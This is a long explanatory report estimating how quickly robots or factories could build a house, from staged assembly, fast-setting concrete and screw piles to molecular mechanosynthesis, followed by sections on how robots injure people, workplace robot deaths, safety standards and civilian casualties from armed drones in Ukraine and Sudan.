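A factory could in principle be much faster by joining parts in stages. If a house has a million parts and each workstation joins ten pieces into one, the first stage leaves 100,000 pieces, the second leaves 10,000, and the sixth leaves one house. If every stage takes 90 seconds, the whole sequence takes nine minutes. Each workstation makes nine joins per stage, or one every ten seconds. That pace isn't superhuman for small parts, but it would be for the last stage, where machines have to join pieces of about ten tonnes each.

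The critical path in such a factory grows only with the logarithm of the number of parts, so a house with many parts can still have a short lead time. Cost is a barrier, however, because the factory needs about 111,000 workstations. Each workstation is free again after 90 seconds, so the factory could finish 960 houses a day, or 350,000 a year, which is more than a third of all the single-family houses completed in the United States each year. One plant would have to serve a large part of the country to stay busy, but a lead time of ten minutes leaves no time for transport. Vernon notes that even flat panels are expensive to ship, which keeps the market around each factory small.

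Large pieces are also hard to place quickly. If a house arrives as 13 modules, as Sekisui's do, one crane placing them all in ten minutes has 46 seconds for each, including hooking it up and returning for the next. A load on 20 m of cable takes about nine seconds to swing back and forth, and pulling it harder makes it swing more. Several cranes, or machines that hold the module rigidly, could plausibly place the modules in time, but that would leave almost no time to connect the pipes and cables between them.

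### A hundred tonnes in ten minutes

The materials also have to be moved into place in time. *Resource Efficiency in the Construction Sector* (2022) calculated the mass of 46 German residential buildings, without basements, from their working drawings. Single-family houses averaged 0.71 tonnes per square metre of gross floor area if built of wood, and 1.39 if built of brick, concrete or other mineral materials. At those averages, a house the size of San Diego's would weigh about 100 tonnes in wood or 195 in mineral materials. Older or larger houses can weigh more. *Quantification of urban mitigation potentials* reports that single-family houses in the German city of Essen contain 309 tonnes of materials on average, mostly concrete.

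| House | Mass | Flow for a day | Flow for an hour | Flow for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, 140 m² | 100 t | 1.2 kg/s | 28 kg/s | 167 kg/s |
| Mineral materials, 140 m² | 195 t | 2.3 kg/s | 54 kg/s | 325 kg/s |
| Average in Essen | 309 t | 3.6 kg/s | 86 kg/s | 515 kg/s |

A flow of 167 kg a second means moving about eight 20 kg pieces every second, or one 500 kg panel every three seconds. This is another reason to use large parts, because a site has a limited number of openings and routes that pieces can pass through without colliding. Lifting all of them still takes less than one kilowatt-hour.

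Delivery is harder to arrange than lifting. The hundred tonnes of materials in a house fill at least four large trucks, and one missing box can stop the whole crew. For a one-day house, Vernon proposes parking trailers next to the plot with about one and a half houses' worth of ordinary supplies. The supplier would charge only for what the crew used, as already happens in oil fields, so nobody would need an exact count of every board. For a ten-minute house, those 150 tonnes would have to be within a few metres of where they will be installed, in the order the machines need them, before building starts.

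### Concrete

Concrete hardens through hydration, a chemical reaction in which cement powder and water form a solid that binds the sand and gravel together. The reaction uses up water, so concrete hardens even when it is submerged. Ordinary concrete takes hours to become solid, and engineers usually judge its strength after 28 days.

Other cements gain strength much faster. Concrete made with belitic calcium sulfoaluminate cement reaches a compressive strength of about 31 megapascals in about an hour, according to Kim and Foster-Goodman's *Enhancing resiliency with BCSA cement concrete* (2019). Concrete Construction's *How to Make the Most of Fast-Setting Concrete* (2018) gives a lower figure for the same kind of cement, 3,000 psi (21 megapascals) in about two hours, presumably for a different mix. This concrete also takes know-how to place, according to the same article.

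A timber house puts very little pressure on its foundation. If 50 tonnes rest on 60 m of wall that is 10 cm thick, the pressure under the walls is

$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 9.8}{60 \times 0.1} \approx 82{,}000 \text{ pascals}$$

or 0.08 megapascals, nearly 400 times less than 31. Builders therefore don't need the full strength before they put up the walls. They need a surface that can take footsteps, machines and anchor bolts. Builder reports that crews could build on Tyler's foundation mix after 30 minutes.

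Building much faster requires concrete that sets sooner, but workers have to spread and level each batch before it stiffens. A slab of 140 m² that is 15 cm thick contains 21 m³ of concrete. A pump that delivers 150 m³ an hour would take more than eight minutes to pour it, leaving less than two minutes for everything else if the house is to be built in ten. Using several pumps and adding the ingredient that speeds setting at the nozzle could shorten the pour, but machines would have to level the slab almost as quickly.

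Heat is the other difficulty. Concrete typically contains 350 kg of cement per cubic metre, and each kilogram releases about 350 kilojoules of heat as it hydrates. The total, about 120 megajoules per cubic metre, would warm the concrete by about 50 °C if none escaped. An ordinary slab releases this heat over days, and much of it escapes. Heat travels only about 2 to 3 cm through concrete in ten minutes, so the middle of a slab that hydrated that fast would stay hot. A 10 m slab would shrink by about 5 mm when it later cooled by 50 °C, and it would probably crack if the ground or a cooler part of the slab held it in place. San Diego's cracked slab fits this explanation, though poor grading could also have cracked it.

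Weather makes the timing less certain because the reaction runs faster in warm concrete. *Early-Age Curing Temperature Sensitivity and Strength Characteristics of Rapid Set Concrete Materials* (2025) links the temperature of rapid-setting concrete to its gain in strength, so that contractors can adapt their methods to the climate. A crew with a minute-by-minute schedule would need to adapt its methods to the weather that day.

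### Plaster, paint and glue

Drying is slower than setting because water has to leave the material. Gypsum plaster sets within minutes or hours by absorbing water into its crystals, but this takes only about 19 percent of the powder's weight in water. Plasterers add perhaps 60 percent so that they can spread the plaster, and the excess has to evaporate.

Suppose a house has 300 m² of wall covered in 1 cm of plaster, made from three tonnes of powder. About 1.2 tonnes of surplus water have to evaporate, which takes roughly 800 kilowatt-hours, a thousand times the energy needed to lift the whole house. Evaporating it in ten minutes takes nearly 5 megawatts. Airflow is an even tighter limit. A cubic metre of air at 20 °C can hold only about 17 grams of water vapour, so fans would have to replace all the air in the house with perfectly dry air about 200 times, or once every three seconds. Plaster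 heated that fast would also be likely to crack.

Drywall avoids nearly all of this because the boards arrive dry from the factory. Only the joint compound is wet, and some compounds set chemically instead of drying. Evaporating the water in one coat of paint for the whole house takes only about 10 kilowatt-hours, although most jobs need more than one coat. Factories can also finish panels with coatings that harden in seconds under ultraviolet light.

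Glues and sealants also take time to set. Hadrian X's adhesive takes 45 minutes, and a thick bead of ordinary silicone sealant can take days because it hardens from the outside as moisture seeps in. Screws, bolts and clips hold immediately, and a rubber gasket seals as soon as it is compressed.

Glued flooring can also be delayed while the foundation dries, often for weeks with an ordinary slab, because moisture from fresh concrete can loosen it. Concrete Construction notes that calcium sulfoaluminate cement uses up all its free water very early as it hydrates, which should remove much of that wait.

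A house can stand on screw piles instead of poured concrete. These are steel shafts with spiral blades that a machine twists into the ground, and they can carry a load immediately. *LCA of screw pile foundation and lightweight constructions*, a master's thesis, compares them with concrete strips and slabs as foundations for single-family houses with wooden frames. Setting and drying are serious obstacles to building an ordinary house in minutes, but a designer can avoid both by combining screw piles with bolted panels, factory-finished surfaces, gaskets and plug-in cables.

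### Ground, tolerances and inspectors

The ground is harder to redesign than the house. When a house presses on wet clay, water slowly seeps out and the soil settles. If the water has to travel a distance $H$ to escape, 90 percent of the settlement takes about

$$t \approx \frac{0.85\,H^2}{c}$$

where $c$ measures how easily the clay lets water through. For 2 m of soft clay with $c$ at 1 m² a year, that is 3.4 years. No machine on the surface can hurry this much, but piles that reach firm soil can avoid most of it. The torque needed to turn a screw pile also gives a rough measure of the load it can bear, so the machine tests the ground while it works. A buried boulder or an unmapped pipe would still ruin a ten-minute schedule. Poor groundwork may not become visible until later. One family in San Diego spent nearly $5,000 on grading and draining the garden of one of the practice houses, according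 to the Los Angeles Times.

Working on many parts at once also makes it harder to get them to fit. Vernon points out that people building in sequence can cut each piece to suit the one before, which makes up for warped wood and small mistakes. In parallel work, the next piece has already been made, so they can't adjust it this way. If 20 panels in a row each have a random error of about 1 mm, the row will typically be off by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 mm. If a badly set saw makes every panel 1 mm too long, the row will be 2 cm too long. Builders can use factory precision like Sekisui's or joints that tolerate a gap. A one-day schedule also helps, since Vernon estimates that it needs a tenth as much parallel work as a build of under three hours.

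Inspection can be quick. Tyler's crews obtained their certificate of occupancy within their record time. For robot crews, Vernon suggests either a dedicated inspector with each crew or a small team at City Hall that watches video from the robots. But some tests have a minimum length. Plumbers commonly keep pipes under pressure for 15 minutes to check for leaks, which is longer than a ten-minute build would take. A factory can test a bathroom in advance, but not the joints that a crew makes on the plot.

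The lead time as defined here excludes the wait for permits, which comes before digging starts. But buyers would mind waiting several weeks for a permit more if construction took a day than if it took a year. Vernon expects builders with idle robots to press cities for faster approval. He also warns that a customer who changes the design halfway through can ruin any schedule.

### Building from molecules

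All these estimates assume machines that handle boards, panels and concrete. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler instead proposed machines that build objects by placing reactive molecules exactly where they should bond, a process called mechanosynthesis. In his later designs, computers control tiny positioning devices in a desktop-sized factory, conveyors bring the molecules, and larger devices join small parts into bigger ones. Assembly happens in stages, as in the imaginary house factory, but starts from molecules.

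Small machines can complete each motion faster than large ones. An arm 1 m long whose hand moves at 1 m/s takes about a second to cross its own reach, while an arm a millionth as long takes about a millionth of a second at the same speed. Drexler argued that shrinking a factory's moving parts a millionfold therefore makes it a million times as productive for its weight.

If a device made of a million atoms can place a million atoms a second, it places its own weight in material every second. Building a 100-tonne house in ten minutes would then take only 167 kg of these devices, although their frames, conveyors and cooling would add far more weight.

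Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought molecular assemblers were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which he and Eric Drexler argued about this. Smalley had objected that a machine's fingers would be too fat to control all the atoms in a reaction and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would hold whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, much as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells.

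Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but he argued that they work in water and can't make silicon, steel or most other materials used in modern technology. To work without water, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, and that holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules would never meet. He expected a million reliable steps a second.

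In his last letter, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He thought very few reactions would work reliably. Soon afterwards The New Atlantis, a magazine about technology and society, took Drexler's side, writing that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology. But neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle the matter.

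*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

1. They scattered tall molecules over a flat silicon surface. Each useful molecule stood upright on three legs and held a pair of carbon atoms, with an iodine atom as a protective cap.
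2. On a second silicon surface, facing the first, they removed two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive spot.
3. They used a voltage to knock the iodine off one molecule and lined up its carbon pair with the spot.
4. They switched the voltage off and brought the surfaces together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt, until the carbon bonded to the silicon.
5. When they pulled the surfaces apart, the carbon pair broke away from the molecule and stayed on the silicon.

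Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. Single placements succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts (93 percent), and the more complicated steps succeeded 84 to 97 percent of the time. They also added pairs on top of earlier ones to form four-atom chains, a small step towards building in three dimensions.

Success depended heavily on the surface and the tool. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that on bare silicon, without prepared spots, the same molecule left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then redesigned the molecule to be better at removing silicon, mainly by replacing its one germanium atom with carbon. The new version succeeded in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 degrees above absolute zero. They used it to remove about ten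 atoms in sequence.

These are the company's own results. If they hold up, Smalley was wrong that the intended reaction would rarely happen, at least for these molecules. He may still be right about the length of the list, because the experiments cover only a few operations on one material. The machine is also far from a factory. Each placement uses up a molecule, so the operators have to move to a fresh one every time, and nobody has used the method to build a working part of another machine.

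A 100-tonne house contains roughly $5 \times 10^{30}$ atoms if they are mostly carbon. Going from 18 atoms to that number takes about 98 doublings, or about a century at one doubling a year. Factories that could copy themselves might double much faster, but they would have to be built first.

Heat would be a problem even for a mature version. If placing each atom wasted one electronvolt, a typical energy scale for chemical reactions, building the house in ten minutes would release heat at 1.3 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. To keep the house from warming by more than about 100 °C without cooling, the machines could waste at most about a hundredth of an electronvolt per atom. The carbon–germanium bond that breaks in the Ottawa experiments has an energy of about 5.2 electronvolts, so the machines would need to recover nearly all the energy of each reaction. Building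 a lighter house from stronger materials would help, as would making and storing blocks in advance, though the lead time would then include making them.

### What a day, an hour and ten minutes would require

The number of robots needed depends on how much work the house takes. The table uses Vernon's range and San Diego's much lower figure, and it assumes that the robots work at human speed and never wait.

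| | A day | An hour | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots for 1,500–5,000 hours of work | 63–208 | 1,500–5,000 | 9,000–30,000 |
| Robots for 860 hours of work | 36 | 860 | 5,160 |
| Flow of materials for 100 tonnes | 1.2 kg/s | 28 kg/s | 167 kg/s |

One or two hundred robots could build a house in a day, without any new physics, if they could do every trade about as fast and as reliably as people. Several hundred slower robots could also do it if they fit on the plot. The builder would also need fast-setting concrete, stacked supplies, an inspector on call and a design that nobody changes. Tyler's critical path was about three hours, an eighth of a day. Robots still lack the necessary skill, above all at wiring, plumbing and finishing.

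The main obstacle to building a house in an hour is the critical path, the steps that must be done one after another. Even without the foundation, taping and painting, those steps on Tyler's list take about 90 minutes. To go faster, the builder would need screw piles and large factory-finished parts that arrive with the work inside the walls already done. An hour on site then looks achievable with large cranes and robots that can make the final connections. Finishing within an hour of the order is much harder, because a factory close to the plot would have to make the parts in perhaps half an hour.

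To put up a house on site in ten minutes, several machines working at the same time would have to place about a dozen finished modules on piles that take only a few minutes to install. The pipes and cables would have to connect automatically, and the city would have to accept a leak test shorter than the usual 15 minutes. This would take extraordinary engineering, but nothing in mechanics or chemistry rules it out. If the ten minutes also had to include building the modules, the factory would have to be very close to the plot. Even if building them took only six minutes, a two-minute truck journey at 60 km/h would cover only 2 km. The factory would also need either about 100,000 workstations or a form of molecular manufacturing with which researchers have so far placed 18 atoms in a pattern.

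## How a single robot injures people

A robot strong and fast enough to build a house in ten minutes could kill anyone in its way. Much weaker robots already kill people at work, though usually one at a time. How badly a robot hurts someone depends on its mass and speed, and often more on whether the person can move away.

### Impact, trapping, falls and dropped loads

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) technical manual lists four types of robot accident, according to the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2018). In an impact, the robot's arm hits someone, perhaps because a component failed or the program changed unexpectedly. In a crushing or trapping accident, the arm pins part of the person's body against other equipment.

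Gravity causes injuries too. A gripper can drop its load, a humanoid can topple onto somebody, and a technician can fall while servicing a robot. A moving object with mass $m$ and speed $v$ has kinetic energy

$$E = \frac{1}{2}mv^2$$

so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. The table assumes typical masses for the humanoid's arm and the car. It counts only the factory arm's load and treats the toppling humanoid as a rigid rod 1.7 m tall.

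| Moving object | Mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid's arm, moving slowly | 4 kg | 1 m/s | 2 J |
| Figure 03, walking | 61 kg | 1.2 m/s | 44 J |
| Part that falls 1.5 m | 20 kg | 5.4 m/s on landing | 294 J |
| Figure 03, toppling over | 61 kg | head lands at 7 m/s | about 500 J |
| M-950iA/500 factory arm, swinging a full load | 500 kg | 2 m/s | 1,000 J |
| Car in town | 1,500 kg | 50 km/h | 145,000 J |

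The car has 145 times as much energy as the factory arm's load, mostly because it is faster. The humanoid is much more dangerous when it falls over than when it slowly moves an arm.

### Why trapping is worse than a blow

Only part of a robot's energy goes into the body of the person it hits. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, calculate that part with a simple model of two masses, the robot and the body part, with a spring between them that represents soft tissue. The force on the tissue peaks when both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the tissue has absorbed

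$$E_{\text{tissue}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2$$

where $m_R$ is the robot's effective mass, meaning the mass that resists being pushed at the point of contact, and $m_H$ is that of the body part.

If the robot is much heavier than the body part, the fraction is close to $m_H$, and making the robot even heavier barely changes it. But if a wall holds the body part in place, $m_H$ is effectively infinite, so the fraction equals $m_R$ and the tissue absorbs all of the robot's energy.

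For a forearm, the safety standards use an effective mass of 2 kg, slightly more than it weighs, because part of the upper arm moves with it. At 1 m/s, the forearm would absorb these amounts:

| What hits the forearm | Forearm free to move | Forearm against a wall |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, 4 kg | 0.7 J | 2 J |
| Load on a factory arm, 500 kg | 1.0 J | 250 J |

The 500 kg load is only slightly worse than the light robot arm when it hits a person in the open, but 125 times worse when it hits someone against a wall at the speed of a slow walk.

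The robot's motors may also keep pushing after the impact. Someone in the open can step back, but a trapped person has to wait until the robot stops or somebody frees them. Light robots can crush people too. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) warns that an arm can exert very large forces when it is almost straight, like a person pushing a stuck car with nearly straight legs.

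### Crash tests with robot arms

Haddadin and his colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested a 14 kg robot arm at the crash-test centre of Germany's automobile club. The arm, with an effective mass of about 4 kg, hit a standard crash-test dummy at five speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s. Every measure of injury to the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the safest band on the European scale for cars.

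Haddadin and colleagues then tested heavier industrial robots. They concluded from these results that, by the usual head-injury criteria, a robot of any mass moving at up to about 2 m/s poses no threat to a head that is free to move. The two-mass model explains why the robot's mass matters so little.

This result is easy to overstate. Car crash tests usually begin at about 10 m/s, and engineers designed the injury criteria mainly to separate life-threatening injuries from others, so a robot could break somebody's nose and still score well. The result also covers only blunt contact, so it doesn't apply to a robot holding a knife or a sheet of metal. The team identified clamping as a major source of serious injury to a trapped person, especially with heavy robots.

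Better sensors offer limited protection against impacts. The force of a blow to the head peaks and falls within 6 to 10 milliseconds, and Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2008) note that even instant collision detection would not reduce the injury measures for very rigid head impacts. Detection is much more useful when a robot has trapped somebody, because it can stop the motors from pushing any harder.

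### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure, sued it for wrongful termination on 21 November 2025, according to *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025). Gruendel alleges that he told executives the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". His lawyers say Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct safety complaints, according to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025).

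The complaint alleges that in internal impact tests, the F.02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult's skull, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator, cutting a gash in the steel door. Futurism reports that the gash was a quarter of an inch deep, while Robotics and Automation News reports three-quarters of an inch.

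Figure denies the claims, according to The Rundown Robotics. The company told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his allegations in court.

The alleged force is compatible with the German crash tests because those went only up to 2 m/s, and a malfunctioning arm could move faster. The force would also be higher against a rigid test plate than against a head that could move away. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't mean the robot would fracture a skull in ordinary work.

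### Deaths and injuries at work

The best evidence about actual accidents comes from official records, in which researchers have to search for robots by keyword or read each case.

- Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of deaths at work. Layne worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency.
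- *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) used OSHA's reports of severe injuries.
- Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, read insurance claims from a scheme that covers about two-thirds of the state's workers.
- *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examined reported accidents in South Korea.

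| Study | Place and period | Count | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | a fixed robot catches a worker, often during maintenance |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | United States, 2015–2022 | 77 severe accidents | a fixed robot cuts off a finger or breaks a bone in the head or torso; a mobile one breaks a leg or foot |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | a cut or bruise, with no more than a week off work |
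| *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* | South Korea, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | an operator in a factory |

Of the 41 people who died, 25 were caught in or compressed by equipment and only five were struck by it, which is consistent with the physics of trapping. The robot was fixed in place in 34 cases. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs take workers inside the fence, where it no longer protects them.

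In 1984, a worker entered the enclosure of a die-casting robot without switching the robot off, and it pinned the worker against fixed equipment. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) calls this the first publicly documented robot death in the United States. But Layne mentions an earlier death at a car plant in 1979, where the robot kept working and nobody found the victim for half an hour.

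The death toll is uncertain. NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That is about 50% more than Layne found, over a shorter period. Layne counted only cases whose descriptions confirmed that a robot was involved, and he thinks his search probably missed some. Both counts average between one and three deaths a year.

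The number of deaths stayed roughly constant over the 26 years Layne studied, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot has therefore probably fallen, although the worldwide figure is only a rough guide to installations in American factories.

Most injuries are minor. In Ohio, 85 percent of the claims involved only medical care or a short absence from work, and one claim was for a death. A fifth of all claims came from overexertion, such as lifting a robot's parts, and in at least 202 claims the robot's power was off. Annual claims fell by 51 percent over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that safety standards helped, though other improvements in factory safety may have contributed.

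Falls, slips and trips made up 11 percent of the claims but 30 percent of the cost. Construction had 15 claims, and five falls caused nearly all of their $1.29 million cost. On a building site, climbing because of a robot or tripping over it may be more dangerous than its moving arm.

### Force limits in the current standard

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, allows people to share a workspace with a robot under certain conditions. The robot can stop when somebody enters, slow down as they approach, move only while a person guides it by hand, or limit the force of any contact. The 2025 revision applies the term "collaborative" to particular uses of a robot rather than to the robot itself, since an arm that is safe holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a blade.

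The force limits are based on pain rather than injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when pain began. For contact shorter than half a second, the standard allows at least twice the force it allows for longer contact. The limit for the back of the hand is 280 newtons during the first half second and 140 newtons after that, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022).

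There is no single speed limit for contact. It follows from the force limit $F_{\max}$ and the stiffness $k$ of the tissue:

$$v_{\max} = F_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{m_R + m_H}{k\,m_R m_H}}$$

For example, if a hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the 280-newton limit allows the following maximum speeds.

| Robot's effective mass | Hand free to move | Hand trapped |
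|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 1.4 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 500 kg | 1.3 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

A robot carrying 500 kg would have to slow to 5 cm a second wherever it might trap a hand. At that speed, it would take a minute to move a wall panel 3 m.

Zanella and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't apply the formula to trapped body parts and only lowers the permitted force for longer contact. They recommend treating a trapped person as a separate case. The standard's simple estimate of effective mass is often too high, which slows robots down unnecessarily, although in some positions it is too low.

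### Robots that need power to stay upright

Cutting the power is a simpler protection used alongside fences and force limits. When somebody opens the gate to a factory arm or steps through a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening), switches disconnect the motors and the arm stops. But a two-legged robot falls over if its power is cut, and may land on the person the stop was meant to protect.

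In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues investigated this problem at Siemens, which makes industrial safety equipment. They put a small Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 m work area with a light curtain across the open side. If a person interrupts the beams, a safety computer sends a wireless signal and the robot stops while keeping its balance. The robot also stops if it loses the wireless connection.

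Engineers can calculate how reliable the equipment outside the robot is. In a comparable Siemens system, the parts that detect a person and order the stop fail dangerously about $5.9 \times 10^{-9}$ times per hour, or once in 170 million hours. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for the robot's response, because it depends on a balancing program that runs on an ordinary computer. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim that the whole system is certifiably safe.

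Halting in the middle of a step is especially hard. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) presents a neural network that predicts whether a robot could stop safely if somebody pressed the emergency button at that moment, so the system can intervene before a safe stop becomes impossible. Its developers demonstrated it on a G1, but a prediction that is usually right is weaker than the guarantee factories get from a power switch.

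Existing standards don't fully cover robots that move around and balance themselves. Most were written on the assumption that a robot is fixed or stable when standing still, according to the engineering association IEEE (2025). BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, while the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance themselves.

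To fill this gap, a committee has been reviewing a draft standard, ISO 25785-1, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It would apply only in industrial environments, which ISO defines elsewhere as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Robots in shops and homes fall under ISO 13482, a standard from 2014. ISO's *Robotics* (2024) is a draft revision of that standard.

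### Why accidents stay small

All the deaths that Layne found in 26 years total fewer than the 51 needed to meet the Californian threshold in a single incident. One reason the toll is low is that most industrial robots are fixed in place. The M-950iA/500 reaches 2.83 m in every direction, which covers an area of about 25 m². More than 50 people could be within its reach only if they stood at least two to a square metre, and a fence normally keeps out everyone except a technician or two. Cutting the power also stops the arm if something goes wrong.

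A humanoid in a shopping centre lacks most of these protections. The area it can reach moves with it, no fence surrounds it, and cutting its power can make it fall on somebody. The people nearby have no training, and some are children. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) cites tests in which a 200 kg mobile robot hit a child dummy fixed to a wall at 2 and 6 km/h. At 6 km/h, the robot had 278 joules of kinetic energy, nine times as much as at 2 km/h.

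Accidents will probably become more common as robots move into public places, but each one should still hurt few people. A humanoid can only hit or fall on people within about two metres, and most people can get away from it. To injure more than 50 people, a single robot would generally need a weapon, the mass and speed of a vehicle, or control over something more dangerous than its own body. Otherwise, injuring that many people would require many robots to fail at the same time.

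## Armed drones and mass casualties in war

Armed drones are the only robots that kill people in large numbers today. Most of the limits that keep robot accidents small don't apply to them. A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board, and an armed one either drops a weapon or crashes into its target and explodes. It doesn't need the strength of a factory arm because the explosive does the damage, and an army can send hundreds of drones in one night.

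### Civilian deaths in Ukraine and Sudan

The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's monthly report, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), has one of the most careful counts of drone casualties. The mission lists only deaths and injuries that it has verified itself, according to Bluewin's *UN* (2026). Its teams visit attack sites and talk to victims and witnesses. They count only civilians, so the figures exclude soldiers.

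The table covers short-range drones, which both armies fly near the front line. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Interfax-Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), and those for the first half of 2026 come from Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026).

| Period | Killed by short-range drones | Injured | Share of all civilian deaths |
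|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 11% |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 23% |
| January–June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | 30% |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 18% |

The share fell in October mainly because other weapons killed more people. Short-range drones killed about 70 civilians a month in the first half of the year, almost the same number as in October. Deaths from glide bombs, which planes release at a distance, doubled from September to 92 in October. A local ceasefire may also have reduced casualties in the Kherson region.

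Deaths from long-range drones are harder to count because the mission groups them with deaths from missiles. Together, these weapons killed 177 civilians in October, so drones of all kinds killed between 68 and 245 civilians that month. The count is least reliable in Russia and the territory it occupies, where the mission can't check most reports. It verified 12 civilian deaths from all weapons in occupied territory in October, while Russian authorities claimed at least 90 there and 59 in Russia itself.

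Drones have killed even more civilians in Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. The UN Human Rights Office confirmed over 2,230 civilian deaths in the war from January to October 2026, and drones caused over 1,630 of them, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), a copy of a UN press release. The office thinks the true numbers are probably higher. Drone strikes killed at least 306 people in the first three weeks of October, allAfrica reported that month.

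In the first half of the year, drones killed about 1,110 civilians in Sudan, more than two and a half times as many as short-range drones killed in Ukraine. The two sides in Sudan almost certainly have far fewer drones than Russia and Ukraine. Sudan's toll is probably so high partly because strikes there hit crowded places with little protection, including markets at least 39 times in six months. Ukraine, by contrast, has air-raid sirens, shelters and nets over many roads near the front.

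NDTV's *Over 1,000 Civilians Died In Sudan Drone Strikes* (2026) reports a separate count by ACLED, an American group that tracks wars. It found that drones killed at least 2,670 people, including combatants, in Sudan in 2025. Deaths rose by 600 percent from the year before, or sevenfold, while attacks rose by 81 percent. The average attack therefore killed nearly four times as many people ($7/1.81$). Better reporting could account for some of that increase.

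### Few single strikes reach the threshold

These totals are far above 50, but the threshold taken from the Californian and New York laws applies to a single incident. allAfrica reported that a strike on a market in North Kordofan in February 2026 killed 28 civilians and injured 13, and that a strike on a shelter for displaced people the next day killed 26 and injured 15. By these figures, each strike killed or injured 41 people, ten fewer than the threshold requires.

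A large raid can pass the mass-casualty threshold. One night in June 2026, Russia launched 656 long-range drones and 73 missiles at Ukraine, killing at least 22 civilians and injuring 145, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026). Counted as one incident, the raid meets the threshold if at least 29 of the injuries were serious. The number of victims hit by drones is unknown because missiles struck the same cities.

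In a clearer case of mass casualties, several bombs dropped by ordinary aircraft struck a school in Komyshuvakha, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 2 November, where people had gathered to receive aid. Ukrainian authorities put the death toll at 72, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026). Armed drones, by contrast, have killed large numbers of people mostly through thousands of smaller attacks.

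### How many drones armies make, and how many get through

Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16 million drones made in 2025 includes toys and camera drones. Figures for military drones come mainly from governments at war. Ukrainian officials have said their country made about 2.2 million in 2024, and President Vladimir Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million that year. No outsider has audited either number, and both governments benefit from looking well supplied. Both totals also include unarmed surveillance drones.

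Many drones never reach a target. In the June raid, the Ukrainian Air Force counted hits by 33 of the 656 drones (5 percent) and 33 of the 73 missiles (45 percent). The air force was judging its own performance, and some drones in such raids are decoys that were never meant to hit anything. Debris from drones that defenders shoot down can still hurt people.

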